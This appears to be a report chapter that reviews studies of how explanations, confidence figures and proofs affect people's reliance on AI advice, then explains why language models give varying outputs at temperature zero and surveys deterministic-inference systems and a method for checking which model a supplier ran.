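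Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier evidence in favour of explanations. In the studies they reviewed, people became more accurate when they saw an AI's explained advice, but the AI alone was more accurate than the people and the AI together. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%, so almost anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy.

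They therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. One group in each task worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of these groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a researcher. Participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they could not do by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

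On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. This rose to 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When they also saw LIME's highlighted words, it was 88%, which is not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people and AI together also beat either alone, and explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy.

This lack of an overall effect is an average of two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to readers, who then learned to rely on it less.

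Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, the researcher had written a logical-sounding argument for every option, so even the AI's wrong answers came with plausible support. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations based on the researcher's choice of phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. In a sample of written comments from participants who had seen explanations, about 9% mentioned using them to read faster and only 5% to check the AI's reasoning.

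Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for each of the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but that only helps if they can find the right answer without it, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Readable models and large mistakes

The readable models that Rudin recommends are faithful explanations of themselves, but people can still use them badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw the weights. On typical apartments every version gave the same rounded prediction,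 so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-feature model, although copying it would have made them more accurate on average. They said they were slightly more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so again what people said differed from what they did.

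The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd ratio, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weights showed its cause. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

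The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to measure the model's influence as

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

An officer who first puts an applicant's risk at 10%, sees a score of 30% and moves to 20% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But people who saw a readable model were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of the readable models essentially disappeared. People had apparently been so focused on the model's numbers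 that they overlooked the unusual apartment. The lender could have officers record their own view before they see a score, and could flag unusual applications.

These results do not refute the case for readable models. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and the finding about mistakes depends mainly on one invented apartment. A doctor could spot an error like the asthma one in the pneumonia data by studying the whole model before anyone used it, which is a different task from glancing at a formula while making a dozen estimates. The experiments do count against assuming that officers will catch more of a model's errors simply because they can see how it works.

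### Clinicians shown biased models

Medical training does not necessarily protect people from bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

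Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4%, compared with their accuracy without AI, when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4% is the combined effect of the predictions and explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations helped. The fall is more relevant to the argument from testing, which assumes that someone who sees a model's reasons can tell when its good results will not carry over. These clinicians had the relevant expertise, but seeing the explanations did not protect them. However, they were reading written cases rather than treating patients, and a different kind of explanation might have served them better.

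A smaller study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, separated the effect of an AI's predictions from that of its explanations. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with the AI's predictions (87.7%), and then with a saliency map as well (88.5%). The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons always saw it last and so had the benefit of practice.

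### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, corrected for small samples.

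The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the pair did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
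| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If this is right, officers are least able to correct the network on the kinds of application where they most need its help.

Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give these topics less attention. That goes somewhat beyond the result, because the average effect can be near zero when explanations help in some settings and harm in others, as they did within Bansal's experiments. The effects varied a great deal between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to test combinations such as the type of explanation with the type of AI.

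The October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier review, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

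This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks. The gain is relative to people working alone, so explanations could produce it by making people defer to an AI that is better than they are, as in the fake-review study. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a corresponding gain over whichever does better alone, the people or the AI. They also call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and they did not correct for making many comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a language model's explanation can contain facts and arguments that a saliency map cannot, so explanations may really have become more useful.

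### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making (2022)* reports evidence that explanations can make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Earlier research had achieved this by forcing people to think harder about the explanations. The paper argues that this is unnecessary if an explanation makes the advice easy enough to check, and that experiments must account for how much effort the task and the checking each require.

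Suppose that one in ten of the language model's salary figures is wrong, and that catching an error saves an officer 30 minutes of work later. If checking always reveals an error when there is one, it saves her 3 minutes per figure on average (0.1 × 30). She will therefore accept the model's figure unchecked if she would need 20 minutes to work out the salary from the documents, even if it comes with an explanation that takes 15 minutes to check. But if the explanation points to the right line of the payslip and she can check it in one minute, she will look. Over-reliance falls because the explanation has made finding a mistake quick enough to be worthwhile. She would not have needed the explanation if she could have worked out the salary herself in a minute.

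Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. An account of how the AI reasoned is not enough. They add that in most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would explain why so many experiments find no benefit from explanations.

This account fits much of the evidence. A saliency map on a brain scan shows which area influenced the model, but the surgeon still has to decide whether there is a tumour there. Refuting a written argument for a wrong answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as solving the question. For the lender, the account implies that a page reference beside an extracted salary will help officers, but SHAP scores beside a predicted default will help them very little, because the scores cannot show whether the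 applicant will repay.

Defenders of the account could easily explain away counterexamples if they decided which explanations had allowed verification only after seeing the results. A fair test would first measure how long people take to check each explanation and how often they get it right, then see whether these measurements predict the effect on decisions. The account also covers only people who act on an AI's advice, not applicants who want to contest a refusal.

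Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. If the network is right about 95% of applicants of some type and an officer is right about 80%, following the network is a sensible strategy for her, even in a case where it turns out to be wrong and the outcome suggests she relied on it too much. When nobody can verify individual predictions, officers can do no better than follow a good strategy, and for that they need evidence of how reliable the network is on different kinds of case.

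### Showing people how uncertain a model is

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested whether information about reliability leads people to trust a better model more. Their 196 participants imagined running a company and choosing a system to read handwritten digits. They all compared a model with accuracies of 99% and 80% on two datasets with one that had accuracies of 95% and 90%. The second is the better choice, because the first model's larger drop suggests that it has partly memorised its data. Participants trusted the second model more, rating it 2.37 against 2.95 for the first on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust.

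About half of the participants also saw a visual explanation for another pair of models. It was a map of the whole dataset, shaded by how uncertain the model was, with some sample digits. One model was uncertain about badly written digits, and the other about much more of the data, including digits that were easy to read. Participants trusted the first model more (2.91 against 3.51). However, people who saw the map were no more satisfied with their explanation than people who saw only percentages, and they did not trust it more. The paper reports that they mistrusted it significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

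These results show that people can rank two models correctly, and that two percentages can be enough to do so. They might still trust both models too much, and Newen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether trust matched reliability exactly. They also measured ratings rather than decisions. Bansal's participants saw a confidence figure with every recommendation and did use it. Of those who mentioned it in their comments, about a quarter said they distrusted the AI when the figure fell below a cut-off, typically between 80% and 90%. Because every group with AI advice saw these figures, the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the joint accuracy of person and AI.

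### Certificates and proofs as signals

Most users cannot follow a mathematical proof about a neural network, but knowing that one exists could still make them trust the system more. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 520 people recruited online in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them.

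The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four advisers. The first was an AI about whose quality they learned nothing. The second was the same AI with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, which said that it met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes. The third was the AI with a formal proof that it worked correctly and took account of the client's goals and attitude to risk. The fourth was a certified human. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5:

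| | Trust | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a significant effect on trust. The median investment with the verified AI was €15,000 higher than in the other two AI groups, and Tausch and colleagues speculate that the proof may have influenced people's behaviour without their noticing. However, the differences in investment between the AI groups were not significant either (p = 0.538), nor were they in a second test based on ranks. Many people chose round figures such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a median can jump by thousands of euros when a few people choose differently. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that a proof changes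 how much people invest.

People who trusted their adviser more still invested more, and trust accounted for about 24% of the variation in the sums invested. The proof had one significant effect, which was that people who dealt with the verified AI thought they had a clearer idea of how it worked than people who had learned nothing about its quality (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). They had seen no more of its workings than the others had, so this may be the false sense of understanding that Vinuesa and colleagues fear explanations can create.

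At the end, half of the participants learned that their investments had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that they had lost 3% a year. Ratings of the adviser's dependability were 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though participants also read that market conditions had contributed. People gave far more weight to a result that was partly luck than to evidence about the adviser itself, although a loss in a falling market does not contradict a proof that the adviser respects a client's attitude to risk.

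The indifference to the proof may have been partly reasonable. An adviser can match every portfolio to the client's wishes and still choose poor investments, so the proof should raise a client's trust only in the matching. The money was also imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues concede that they did not explain formal verification at length. They suggest that proofs may mean more to professional buyers, who have the time and knowledge to find out exactly what was proved. If so, the lender's purchasing department would be a better audience for a proof than its applicants.

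These experiments varied the explanations, confidence figures or assurances that people saw, but none tested repeatability by giving people two different answers to the same question. The defence architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed predicted that people would abandon a system that did this. If he is right, making a system repeatable would keep people using it whether or not its answers were correct. An officer who gets two different salary figures from the language model for one payslip has good reason to check the payslip, and she would lose that warning if the model gave the same wrong figure every time.

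## How identical inputs can be made to give identical outputs

A loan officer who uploads the same payslip twice may get two different salary figures, even if the lender has turned off random sampling by setting its language model's temperature to zero. The remaining variation comes from the way servers do arithmetic. Engineers can remove it, but most methods slow the servers down, and each works only while the hardware, software and model stay the same.

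### How much answers vary at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five language models on multiple-choice questions from eight tasks. They ran every test ten times at temperature zero, with a fixed seed (the starting number for a program's random number generator). On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15% between its best and worst runs. With a few worked examples before each college mathematics question, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never produced identical text in all ten runs for any question. On navigation puzzles, it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of the questions but repeated its exact text for only 46%. Longer answers tended to vary more.

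They also report a gap of about 70% between the best and worst possible accuracy, but no run produced either score. The best possible accuracy counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a gap of about 94%. The 15% is a better guide to what a user would notice.

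Atil and colleagues ran most of these tests on other companies' servers, so they could only speculate about the cause. But one of the models, Llama-3-8B, gave identical outputs each time when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding it up.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which it rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair after rounding and 8 from the second. These add up to 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012.

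Real formats keep more digits in many of their calculations, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders. This produced 102 different totals, all tiny.

### Why the order depends on other users

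Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many processors that work at the same time. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To keep the processors busy, a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and many kernels divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch.

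Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the numbers between two processors and combines their results:

(a + b) + (c + d)

If there are four requests, both processors have enough to do without splitting, so one of them adds all four numbers in turn:

((a + b) + c) + d

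With the numbers above, the same request gives 1010 alone and 1000 when three others arrive with it. The user cannot see how many others are using the server, so the result seems to vary at random. Thinking Machines concludes that this is the main reason nearly all language model services give varying answers at temperature zero, and says the same effect would occur on other kinds of chip.

When Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results agreed in every bit. It reports that all the kernels a language model uses to produce text are repeatable in this way. This counts against the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, a race between processors in which partial sums arrive in a different order each time, though that can happen in some programs. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception on one type of NVIDIA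 chip. The default kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) produced two different texts in four runs of a single request with nothing else in the batch. The differences disappeared when the researchers switched to other kernels. So server load is not the only cause, and processing requests one at a time does not guarantee repeatability.

The lender's scoring network could also be affected, because it multiplies tables of numbers too. An applicant whose score is almost exactly 0.2 might be accepted when the network scores her alone and declined when it scores her in an overnight batch.

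### How one token changes the rest

A rounding difference affects the text only if it changes which token has the highest score. Qi and colleagues traced one case in which a token's raw score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the next lower value in the number format they used. That was enough to put another token first at step 280, and the rest of the text came out differently.

Such changes matter most when two tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, raising one score by 0.125 gives that token a probability of about 53%, which breaks the tie. If a token already has a probability of 99%, the same change raises it only to about 99.1%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on four models and on chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. Probabilities between 10% and 90% varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0% or 100%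 hardly changed. The lender's model should therefore be fairly stable on a payslip with one clearly labelled salary, and less so on an employer's letter that could describe either a permanent or a temporary job.

Thinking Machines gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later, because 992 responses were still identical at that point.

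Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

When a model uses software tools, the consequences can go beyond wording. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that each required the model to call a function. For two of them, only about 1%, the call changed depending on which other requests were in the batch. But if an agent makes payments, such a change could alter a payment.

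### Kernels that always add in the same order

The lender could avoid some of this variation by turning batching off, but its servers would process far fewer requests. It could also store numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, which makes rounding errors smaller. Earlier work found that this reduces the variation but does not eliminate it, and Fu and colleagues note that it doubles the memory needed for the model's numbers. If the lender only wants officers to see the same figure twice, it can save the first answer and show it again, but that would not help an auditor who wants to rerun the calculation.

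Thinking Machines instead rewrote the kernels so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. A language model needs it in the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales the numbers between layers. For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to divide the work the same way every time. This made the operation about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard software.

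Attention is harder because the list grows with the text. Standard kernels divide the list equally among the free processors, so a list of 1,000 entries might be split into four pieces of 250 on one occasion and two pieces of 500 on another. The rewritten kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. It always divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same however many processors share the work.

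With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to make the new kernels fast.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models on servers, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. The cost is still substantial, though it depends on the program and the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. In Qi and colleagues' tests, vLLM's mode more than doubled the time that requests took.

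This slowdown affects everyone on the server, including users who do not need repeatable answers. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang's ordinary mode produced 931 tokens per second across 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

### Checking tokens and going back

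LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, avoids most of this cost by writing text in the ordinary way and checking it afterwards. It relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels change their order of addition when the size of the batch changes, but for a batch of a given size they treat every position in the same way. A check that always processes the same number of tokens will therefore always give the same result. LLM-42 works as follows:

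1. The model reads the prompt in a repeatable way and produces the first token.
2. It drafts the next few tokens at full speed, in a batch with other requests.
3. It recalculates those tokens together in a pass of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few.
4. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token there with the recalculated one, and discards the rest of the draft.
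5. It also replaces the intermediate results it had stored while drafting, because rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

Suppose the draft continues "The" with "salary is gross", but the check gives "was" instead of "is". LLM-42 keeps "salary", changes "is" to "was", discards "gross" and carries on from there. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

Checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than writing them one by one, and most drafts pass. A longer draft makes checking more efficient but wastes more work when a token fails the check. The model had to write 6.81% more tokens than it delivered with drafts of 32 tokens, and 46.41% more with drafts of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore use short drafts and check several requests together. Even when every request had to be deterministic, the system recalculated at most 10.97% of tokens across eight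 workloads. In the test with 11 requests, one of which had to be deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 in the ordinary mode.

LLM-42 would suit a lender that needs repeatable answers for audits but not for drafting emails. Its advantage shrinks if every request has to be repeatable, and in one such test it was 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Keeping the batch the same size

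Zhao and colleagues use the same property of standard kernels to prevent differences from arising. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, so no other request can affect that stage. It then generates the answers in batches with exactly 256 places. If only 100 requests are active, dummy entries fill the other 156. CoRun also ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch, so a model can reproduce an answer at temperatures above zero if the user supplies the same seed.

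In one test with 32 requests, generating the next token for all of them took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models and six workloads, CoRun produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But CoRun wastes a lot of work when there are few requests, and with a single active request it became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. It is therefore better suited to processing thousands of loan files overnight than to processing one payslip while an officer waits.

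Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model, with answers of up to eight tokens. The texts about Feynman did not diverge until token 103, so comparing eight tokens of text would be a very weak test by itself. Zhao and colleagues also checked that the probability of each chosen token was exactly the same, which can reveal differences too small to change the text. Their argument that longer answers will match relies on a proof that assumes the kernels behave as described.

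Unlike CoRun, Qi and colleagues' BlockLock processes several prompts together. It fixes the number of requests in a batch and pads each prompt to a standard width, so a 180-token prompt might take up 192 places whatever the other prompts contain. Qi and colleagues ran each request ten times alongside different requests and compared every pair of runs. The texts were identical in all pairs with BlockLock, compared with 52.59% of pairs with ordinary batching. The version for vLLM took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than vLLM's ordinary mode.

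This low overhead comes with a narrower guarantee. A request may still get a different answer in a batch of eight than in a batch of four, so the lender would have to choose one batch size and keep to it. Qi and colleagues also report that BlockLock was about three times as fast as their version of CoRun, but that comparison used four requests in a batch with 256 places, the situation CoRun handles worst. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, CoRun was slightly faster.

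### A definition of deterministic inference

These systems protect against different kinds of variation, so "deterministic" does not mean quite the same thing for each. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, propose a definition that applies to a whole system. Inference is the process of running a trained model. Let W be the configuration, which includes the model's weights, the number format, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect the values. Let T₁ and T₂ be two periods of operation under the same W, with request r₁ arriving in the first and r₂ in the second. For each token that a request receives, the system records the token and the raw scores behind it. The list of these records for request r during period T is view(r, T). The system is deterministic if, for every such pair of periods and requests,

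prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler(r₁) = sampler(r₂)

implies

view(r₁, T₁) ≼ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≼ view(r₁, T₁)

Here sampler(r) is the initial state of whatever chooses the tokens, including any random seed, and A ≼ B means that list A is identical to the beginning of list B. The formula means that two requests with the same prompt and starting state must receive the same tokens and exactly the same raw scores up to the end of the shorter list. One list may be shorter because the server had not finished that answer.

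This is a form of bitwise determinism, so two runs that produce the same text can still fail if any raw score differs in its last bit. The definition allows the server to vary everything else, such as which requests it combines and what it has stored from earlier ones. It does not require that the server ever finish an answer or that the answer be right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system whose scores are always zero would satisfy it.

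### Tests of the deterministic modes

Qin and colleagues used this standard to test the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two different attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and Triton. They compared raw scores after changing one of four things:

- the other requests in the batch
- the size of the pieces in which the server read a long prompt
- whether the model had written the earlier tokens itself or read them as part of the prompt
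- whether the server reused results it had stored from an earlier request.

On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang with Triton passed every comparison for the first two changes, but only 3 of 384 for the third and 13 of 14 for the fourth. On Gemma3-4B, every combination failed in every category:

| Gemma3-4B: comparisons that matched | Other requests | Pieces of prompt | Written or read | Stored results |
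|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

A long request from one user can alter the scores for another, partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether to enforce this restriction, and the result also affects how it divides the arithmetic.

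A mismatch in raw scores often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues say these mismatches are not necessarily bugs. They were also comparing the two programs with their own system. Still, a lender that turned on a deterministic mode after reading that it worked with Llama could easily be wrong to expect the same with Gemma, so it should test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

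### What Vosti's proof covers

Qin and colleagues built a system called Vosti to meet their definition. It selects its kernels in advance for a given model and machine, and never changes them in response to load. It reuses a stored result only after checking that the earlier tokens are exactly the same. Vosti passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models.

Tests cannot cover every possible mix of requests, so Qin and colleagues also give a mathematical proof in two parts. The first part covers the program that schedules requests and manages stored results. It shows that the scores for each token depend only on the configuration and the tokens before it, provided that the kernels behave as specified. The second part shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. Qin and colleagues checked the first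 part with a tool called Verus and the second with a program they wrote themselves. The first part needed about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code.

In their proof, Qin and colleagues trust the compiler, which turns the kernels into GPU instructions, and the GPU itself. They also trust their own kernel checker and the link between the two parts of the proof, which no tool has verified. They assume that certain numbers in the attention calculation never become infinite, and the system does not check this while it runs. The 5,488 comparisons could have exposed a mistake in these assumptions, at least on the machines tested.

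Vosti runs on only one GPU, so it cannot serve the largest models. It also does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In some of these models, each part accepts a limited number of tokens, so other users' requests can affect which part handles a token, and that would change the calculation itself as well as its rounding. When generating text, Vosti was 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both programs.

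### Changes that no guarantee covers

These guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration. A new chip may split the same sum differently, and so may a new software version on the old chip. Thinking Machines notes that even a single multiplication may give a different value after such a change. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and ways of splitting a model across several GPUs. Qi and colleagues treat each type of GPU as needing its own tests, and Qin and colleagues add compiler changes to the list. A lender that wants to reproduce a disputed salary figure three years later would have to keep the old model, the old software and a working machine of the same type. It would also have to put off security updates or accept that they might change the figure.

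The model's weights are part of the configuration too. If the lender uses a supplier's online service, the supplier can replace the model without telling anyone, and a guarantee about the old model would not cover the new one. Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting when a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version by comparing its outputs over time. This is difficult on an ordinary service, because a different answer may only mean the server was busy. On a deterministic service, the lender could submit the same fifty payslips every morning, and any difference would show that something in the configuration had changed. Fifty identical answers would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since a new model might read those payslips the same way and others differently.

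## What repeatable output shows and does not show

Faults are much easier to fix when they repeat. Suppose the lender's language model misreads one payslip in 3% of runs. An engineer rewrites the instructions in the prompt and tries the payslip again. The model reads it correctly, but it would have done so 97% of the time without the change. She would need 99 correct runs in a row before the chance of such a streak under the old prompt fell below 5%. If the model is repeatable and misreads the payslip every time, a single correct run shows that her change affected how the model reads that payslip.

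Repeatability also helps with testing software updates and investigating accidents. The lender can run the model on the same 500 payslips before and after an update, which programmers call regression testing, and attribute any differences in its answers to the update. If an agent pays the wrong person, investigators can give it the same documents, watch it make the same payment, and then change one document at a time to find the cause.

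### Checking which model ran

A lender that rents an open-weight model can detect a change by comparing the supplier's answers from day to day, but matching answers do not show that the supplier ever ran the declared model. The supplier could have stored the model's numbers less precisely from the start, or its software could have a bug. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

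The lender could run the same prompts on a trusted copy of the model. If both sides had the same machines and deterministic software, the outputs would have to be identical. But suppliers use different chips and programs, so even honest answers differ a little. Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, allows for this:

1. The supplier and the checker agree on a seed, from which both generate the same random numbers.
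2. For each possible token, the supplier's program computes z + T × g, where z is the raw score, T is the temperature and g is the token's random number. It writes the token with the highest total. This is a standard way to sample, and it gives each token its usual probability.
3. The checker feeds the finished answer to the trusted copy and computes the same totals. This is cheaper than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
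4. For each token, the checker subtracts the total of the supplier's token from the highest total. The gap is zero if both sides chose the same token.
5. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs that it knows to be honest.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the next token must be "permanent", "temporary" or "unclear", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3, which are added to the scores to give totals of 2.1, 2.0 and 0.3, so the checker expects "permanent". If the supplier wrote "temporary", its total is 0.1 below the highest, and rounding could explain the difference. If the supplier wrote "unclear", the difference is 1.8, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Without the seed, "unclear" would not have looked suspicious, because the model gives it a probability of 9%.

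When Karvonen and colleagues ran the declared model honestly, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. To simulate a cheating supplier, they compressed a model by storing its numbers with 4 bits instead of 16. In more than 99.9% of pairs, a 300-token sample from the compressed model had a larger average gap than an honest sample. Compressing only the intermediate results that the server keeps while generating text was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

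A wider tolerance makes small deviations harder to catch. When the researchers accepted output from several kinds of chip as honest, their standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0 on one of the three models. Even with 10,000 tokens, it ranked only 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A few thousand tokens were enough when the checker and the supplier had the same set-up.

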